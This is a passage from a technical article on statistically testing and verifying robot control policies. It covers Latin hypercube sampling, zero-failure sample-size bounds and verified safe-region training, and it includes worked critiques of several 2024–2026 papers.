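Some of these changes may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA chooses its actions partly at random. Suppose the changed factors had no effect and each run had the model's usual 2.4 per cent chance of failing. About 13.6 per cent of cases would then fail at least one of six runs, and nearly all of these would pass the seventh. Chance alone could therefore produce more compensated successes than the 8.75 per cent that Sawada and Kasahara measured at the mildest severity. But it would produce emergent failures in only about 2 per cent of cases, well below the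 9.75 per cent they measured.

Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of the three models that act partly at random, and the rates changed by less than 3 percentage points. This doesn't show that the changes weren't random, since random changes would also occur at a steady rate. The evidence is stronger for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which are not among those three. At the mildest severity, 29 per cent of UniVLA's cases changed outcome.

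At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed the joint test more often than the product of its six separate success rates predicts. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Fei and colleagues for pairs, because the two predictions count failures in unchanged conditions differently. OpenVLA-OFT fails about 3 per cent of the time in those conditions. Multiplying six success rates counts these failures six times, while the rule for pairs counts them once.

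Six factors that are each either changed or not give 64 combinations. Sawada and Kasahara ran eight of them: no change, each factor alone, and all six together. An emergent failure needs at least two factors, but their data can't show whether two are enough. They note that finding out would require testing combinations of two to five factors. Running all 15 pairs on OpenVLA-OFT's 54 emergent failures would take only 810 runs and would show how many of the failures a test design that covers pairs could find.

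### Latin hypercube sampling

Parameters such as friction and mass vary continuously, so a three-level design leaves out most of their range. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used *Latin hypercube sampling* to spread the runs over the whole range. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, AgentAI, and contains several errors, so its numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as facts about robot arms.

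The policy is a scripted controller, which follows fixed rules to make a simulated Franka Panda arm pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. A run succeeds if the object comes to rest within 3 centimetres of its target. Kim varied eight parameters:

- friction, from 0.05 to 1.2;
- the object's mass, from 0.05 to 2 kg;
- how far its centre of mass is from its middle;
- its size, from 2 to 12 cm;
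- errors in the arm's joint positions, up to 0.04 radians;
- the number of obstacles, from zero to five;
- the object's shape, with four options;
- its placement, with eight options.

A grid with ten levels for each of the five continuous parameters and every option for the other three would have 19.2 million points. At Kim's speed of about 1.6 seconds per run, the full sweep would take almost a year.

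A Latin hypercube sample of N runs works as follows.

1. Divide each parameter's range into N equal slices.
2. Draw one value from each slice.
3. Shuffle the values separately for each parameter.
4. Combine the first value of every parameter into the first run, the second values into the second run, and so on.

Each slice of each parameter therefore occurs exactly once. 10,000 runs test the arm with 10,000 different friction values and 10,000 different masses, while a grid of the same size would repeat a few values of each.

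The sample still covers combinations of parameters sparsely. A grid with 10,000 points in eight dimensions has 10,000^(1/8), or about 3.2, levels per axis. Kim gives 5.6, but that many levels would take nearly a million runs. If each parameter's range is divided into ten bins, each bin contains about 1,000 runs, each combination of bins for two parameters about 100, for three about ten, and for four about one. The sample can therefore measure the average effect of one or two parameters well, but most combinations of five or more bins go untested.

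Kim applied the method only to the five continuous parameters and chose values for the other three at random. Those three have 192 possible combinations, so each combination gets about 52 runs, the same number as a grid with 2.2 levels for each continuous parameter.

### Resampling where success is uncertain

The arm succeeded in 33.3 per cent of the first 10,000 runs. Kim then ran another 10,000 where the outcome seemed most uncertain, using these steps:

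1. Divide the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and calculate the success rate in each bin.
2. Keep the bins with success rates between 30 and 70 per cent.
3. For each parameter, take the range from the lowest to the highest bin kept.
4. Draw the new runs from the box where all five ranges overlap, and place 30 per cent of them in a part of it with low friction and heavier objects.

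This is simpler than fitting a Gaussian process, but the box can miss most of the boundary. Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, each from 0 to 1, and the policy passes whenever x + y is greater than 1. The boundary is then a diagonal of the square. At x = 0.1, the policy passes only if y is above 0.9, so the success rate is 10 per cent. The success rate is between 30 and 70 per cent only for x between 0.3 and 0.7, and the same holds for y. The box formed by these two ranges contains 40 per cent of the diagonal. The second stage would never test the other 60 per cent, however many runs it had.

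Kim's second stage had a success rate of 63.9 per cent, which Kim presents as confirmation that the runs were near the boundary. But this average is 14 percentage points from 50, hardly closer than the first stage's 17. By Kim's count, 31.1 per cent of the new runs were in conditions with a success rate between 30 and 70 per cent, while spreading the runs evenly over the box should have put about 40 per cent there.

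Kim fitted a logistic regression to all 20,000 runs to predict the risk of failure. Its *AUC* is 0.780, which means that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the first stage alone, the AUC is 0.754. The gain is weak evidence for the second stage, because adding that stage also doubled the number of runs and changed the mix of conditions. A fair comparison would use 20,000 evenly spread runs. Kim also reports an AUC of 0.754 for that design, but made only 10,000 such runs with this arm.

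### The friction that a given mass needs

A second logistic regression uses only friction μ and mass m, in kilograms. It predicts the success probability P from

ln(P/(1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691·μ − 0.419·m − 1.400·μ·m.

The last term is the interaction, and it means that friction helps less when the object is heavier. At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, which gives the friction needed for 50 per cent success:

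μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419·m)/(3.691 − 1.400·m).

| Mass | Friction needed for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 |
| 1.4 kg | 1.19 |
| 1.5 kg | 1.32 |

The highest friction tested was 1.2. The formula reaches that value at 1.41 kg, so no tested friction gives the arm a 50 per cent chance with heavier objects. This conclusion rests on little data because Kim spaced friction and mass on a logarithmic scale, which puts most runs at low values. Only about 120 of the first 10,000 runs combined a mass above 1.41 kg with a friction above 0.8. Kim also states that a 1 kg object needs a friction of 0.62, but according to the paper's formula, 0.62 is enough only up to about 0.64 kg.

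The formula shows how the second stage could have missed part of the boundary. For a 1.1 kg object, the formula puts the boundary at a friction of 0.90. About 91 per cent of the first-stage runs had less friction than that, so most runs with such objects failed. Kim reports a success rate of 21.4 per cent for masses between 0.935 and 1.23 kg, so the 30 per cent cut-off would remove these masses even though the boundary passes through them. Kim doesn't report the final ranges, so we can't tell whether they were removed.

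Kim's recommended operating limits, each derived separately, have the same weakness. They allow friction above 0.49, mass below 0.94 kg and joint errors below 0.01 radians. An object of 0.9 kg with a friction of 0.5 satisfies the first two limits, but the formula gives it only a 35 per cent chance of success. Small joint errors would raise that chance, though by Kim's coefficients probably not to 50 per cent. Together the limits describe a box, but friction and mass interact, so the arm is likely to fail in the corner where friction is low and mass is high.

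A success rate of 50 per cent is also too low a standard for a factory. Kim's deployment test requires 92 per cent. According to the formula, the arm reaches that rate only when the object is lighter than 0.25 kg and friction is at least 1.09, which leaves almost no envelope. But the formula averages over the other six parameters, so a predicted 50 per cent could mean that the arm always succeeds with large objects and always fails with small ones. To check this, Kim would have to hold friction and mass fixed and test many combinations of the other parameters.

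## Clearing a whole region by random sampling

Kim's 20,000 runs were too few to map eight parameters. But an engineer who only wants to show that a policy fails in less than 1 per cent of conditions needs about 300 random runs, provided they all pass. This number doesn't depend on how many parameters there are.

### The zero-failure bound

The tester chooses a distribution over the conditions, such as one in which every value in each parameter's range is equally likely, then draws N conditions from it independently and runs the frozen policy once in each. If a run in a condition drawn this way fails with probability p, all N runs pass with probability (1 − p)^N.

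Suppose p is larger than some limit ε. The chance that every run passes is then smaller than (1 − ε)^N. The engineer picks a small number δ and makes N large enough that (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative, gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With this many runs, a policy whose failure probability is above ε has less than a δ chance of passing them all. So if the policy passes every run, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − δ that its failure probability is at most ε.

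For ε = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, N is 299, which takes 50 minutes at 10 seconds per run. For ε = 0.1 per cent, N is 2,995, which takes just over eight hours, compared with 32 years for the ten-level grid over eight parameters. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula because a condition described by eight numbers is still a single draw that passes or fails. Random disturbances during a run don't increase N, since they are part of the draw. The runs must be independent, so the derivation doesn't cover a Latin hypercube sample.

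At 95 per cent confidence, N is roughly 3/ε. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would therefore take about three million runs, unless the engineer knows enough about the likely failures to use importance sampling.

The 95 per cent measures how reliable the test is, not how likely a particular policy is to meet the 1 per cent limit. If a team submits 100 policies that each fail in slightly more than 1 per cent of conditions, about five will pass.

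### Allowing some failures

A good policy can easily fail this test. One that fails in 0.3 per cent of conditions has only a 41 per cent chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. The engineer can instead allow up to m failures and choose N so that

Σ C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to m.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. The left side is the chance that a policy with failure probability ε has at most m failures. With ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, this gives:

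| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a policy with 0.3% failures passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a formula that avoids the sum:

N ≥ (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m·ln(1/δ)))/ε.

It is safe but cautious, and requires 645 runs for one allowed failure where 473 are enough.

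The engineer has to fix m before starting. Suppose 299 runs produce one failure, and the engineer then adds 174 more to reach the 473 in the second row. A policy with a failure probability of exactly 1 per cent now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

### What one number leaves out

The result limits the share of conditions that fail but does not show where they are. In eight dimensions, a block with equal sides and 1 per cent of the volume spans 56 per cent of each parameter's range (0.01^(1/8) ≈ 0.56). A policy could fail everywhere in such a block and still meet the 1 per cent limit. An operator whose conditions vary in only two parameters, with the other six fixed at values inside the block, would then see the policy fail over 32 per cent of the map of those two.

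One extra run, with all eight parameters at the middle of their ranges, would find this particular block, because the block spans more than half of every range. Failures confined to the lowest 1 per cent of the friction range have the same volume, and a run at the lowest friction would find those. A few chosen runs like these are worth adding to the random ones, although they don't count towards N.

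The limit also holds only for the distribution that the engineer sampled. If every value is equally likely, each parameter falls within the block's range 56 per cent of the time, and all eight do so together about 1 per cent of the time. If each parameter instead falls within that range 90 per cent of the time in real use, independently of the others, all eight do so together 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, of the time, and the policy fails 43 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Adding parameters therefore makes the result more sensitive to the assumed distribution, even though it doesn't increase the number of runs, because errors in each parameter's distribution multiply into a much larger error in the failure probability.

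### Enlarging a region while training the policy

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo use random sampling to find a large safe region and train a policy for it at the same time. They want the region Ω with the largest volume for which some policy stays within all safety limits from every starting state in Ω, whatever the disturbances. Among such policies, they want the one with the highest worst-case reward, β. Since they can't solve this problem exactly, they accept a policy that meets the requirements in all but a small share of cases.

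The tests used a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The region covers the starting state, which has four numbers for the cart-pole and 12 for the quadrotor, including position, tilt and speeds. It does not cover mass, friction or other physical properties, but the bound would work the same way if the random draws included them.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Use a simplified linear model to calculate a small region in which a simple controller is provably safe. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one axis per dimension.
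2. Train a neural network on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The training method, an *evolution strategy*, makes random changes to the network's weights and moves them in the direction that scores better.
3. Draw new random scenarios from the region and run the policy in each. If any fail, add them to the training set and go back to step 2.
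4. If none fail, accept the region, lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid and repeat from step 2.
5. If training finds no policy that passes for the longer axis, return to the last accepted policy and leave that axis alone from then on. Stop when no axis can grow.

With ε and δ both set to 1 per cent, the method guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of random scenarios from the final region break a safety limit or earn less than the stated reward. This reward is slightly below β to allow for small variations.

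The paper doesn't give the number of scenarios per check, but the bound requires 459. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) introduced the loop of training and checking in July and reports well over 1,000 consecutive passes at the same settings. Its checking routine comes from work described in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Leva, 2025), where it helped design a controller for a system with 152 continuous state variables in a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

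The same check works on policies that somebody else has trained. In *SMC-ES*, only 6 of 25 publicly available policies for four simulated walking robots passed it. The paper's own policy for a humanoid robot also passed, but the check supports only a limit of 1 per cent on the share of failures, not the claim that the robot "never falls regardless of its initial state".

### Why each check needs new runs

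The bound assumes that the policy and the region were fixed before anyone drew the samples. Suppose a policy fails in 20 per cent of conditions, scattered across the parameter space, and about 60 of 299 random runs fail. If the engineer then cuts a tiny hole in the region around each failed run, all the remaining runs pass, but the region still contains nearly all the conditions in which the policy fails. If the engineer instead retrains the policy until it passes those 299 runs, it may have learned to handle only them and can still fail elsewhere in the region.

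Samples can be reused if the number of candidates is limited and the engineer allows for all of them. Alamo and colleagues show that dividing δ by the number of candidates is enough. For ε = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, choosing among a million controllers listed in advance takes 1,673 runs, which all the controllers can share. A neural network has far too many possible settings for this approach. One with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each would require 2.2 million runs by the same formula.

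Curcio and colleagues therefore draw new scenarios for every check. They add any failures to the training set, retrain the policy, and start the next check from zero. Their guarantee applies only to the policy that passes the last check.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass. With 459 runs per check, a policy that fails slightly more than 1 per cent of the time passes about one check in 100. If training produced 100 such policies in a row, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63 per cent. Alamo and colleagues solve this by giving the k-th attempt a smaller share of δ, in proportion to 1/k². The shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are, and the number of runs per check rises slowly, from 511 for the first attempt to 971 for the tenth and 1,432 for the hundredth.

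*SMC-ES* uses the same δ for every check instead of dividing it. The large number of runs probably makes up for this. A policy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time has less than a 0.000043 chance of passing all 1,000 runs, so the total risk would stay below 1 per cent even with 231 checks.

### Results in simulation and on hardware

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, as the problem statement suggests, the axes grew by about 57 per cent on average in both cases. The quadrotor's factor is larger because it has 12 axes instead of four.

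The quadrotor's starting region surrounds the hover the policy is meant to reach, but fills only 0.45 per cent of the enlarged region. A policy could therefore fail everywhere in the starting region and still meet the 1 per cent limit for the enlarged one. Curcio and colleagues also ran the check on the starting region alone, where their method passed. Four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed the check in both regions. In the enlarged regions, they broke a safety limit in 7 to 20 per cent of scenarios for the cart-pole and 15 to 54 per cent for the quadrotor.

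On a real cart-pole, the team compared the linear controller with two learned policies, one trained with noise in its sensors and motor. They started the cart at three distances from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing. The policy trained with noise settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds in all six conditions, while the one trained without noise took at least 14 seconds. On a real quadrotor flying between waypoints, the policy trained with noise followed the course most closely. The linear controller failed when the fan was on.

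The sampled distribution didn't include the fan or the real machines' physics, so the guarantee doesn't cover these tests. The team also tried policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the check for the small starting region. The first-stage policy trained without noise couldn't stabilise the real cart-pole. Neither of the quadrotor's first-stage policies completed the course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving from simulation to hardware. But the later policies had also trained for longer, which could explain the improvement just as well.

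The check takes little compute in any number of dimensions, but training takes a lot. Training on up to 1,000 processor cores took 1.5 to 2.5 hours for the cart-pole and 14 to 32 hours for the quadrotor.

In an October follow-up, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) apply the same procedure to networks small enough for a microcontroller, using 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory. Engineers usually train a large network and then compress it, but compression produces a different policy, so a guarantee for the large network no longer applies. Cao and colleagues therefore train and check the small network directly.

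### When nobody knows the distribution

Curcio and colleagues chose the distribution themselves, but an operator who flies a drone outdoors can't choose the weather and may not be able to measure it. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) had already derived a guarantee for this case in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. The guarantee requires only a set of environments drawn from the distribution, such as different days, and no formula for the distribution itself.

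They divide the environments into two groups and train the policy on the first. In each environment of the second group, they record many runs and use them to calculate a lower limit on the policy's probability of success. The lowest of these limits becomes the guaranteed performance. The theorem bounds the risk that the policy does worse than this in a new environment.

Here the same environments can both set the guaranteed performance and certify it, despite the rule about new runs, because the researchers choose only one number. There is a level that the policy falls below in exactly a share ε of environments. The lowest of N results can be above that level only if all N are, which has probability (1 − ε)^N, as in the zero-failure bound.

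If the success probabilities were known exactly, 300 environments would limit the risk to 1.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. A few of the estimates could be wrong, so the theorem treats some of the environments as failures, which raises the limit to 2.7 per cent. The limit was the same for all five test problems with 300 environments, although one had 15 parameters and the others had one or two.

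In the 15-parameter problem, a simulated drone had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The guaranteed probability of success was 71 per cent. The policy fell below that in only 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new environments, well within the 2.7 per cent limit. But because that limit applies to environments rather than flights, the guarantee still allows the drone to fail on up to 29 per cent of flights in an ordinary environment.

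Schnitzer and colleagues can also discard the worst environments, which raises both the guaranteed performance and the risk. Without the five worst of the 300, the limit on the risk is 5.2 per cent, and without the ten worst it is 7.5 per cent.

They used up to a million simulated runs in each environment, far more than anyone could fly with a real drone in one day's weather. The environments also have to be drawn independently, which 30 days from the same windy month would not be. A shorter version of the work appeared in 2025 at TACAS, a conference on software verification. The August 2026 paper doesn't cite that version, and its guarantee still depends on a distribution the researchers specify.
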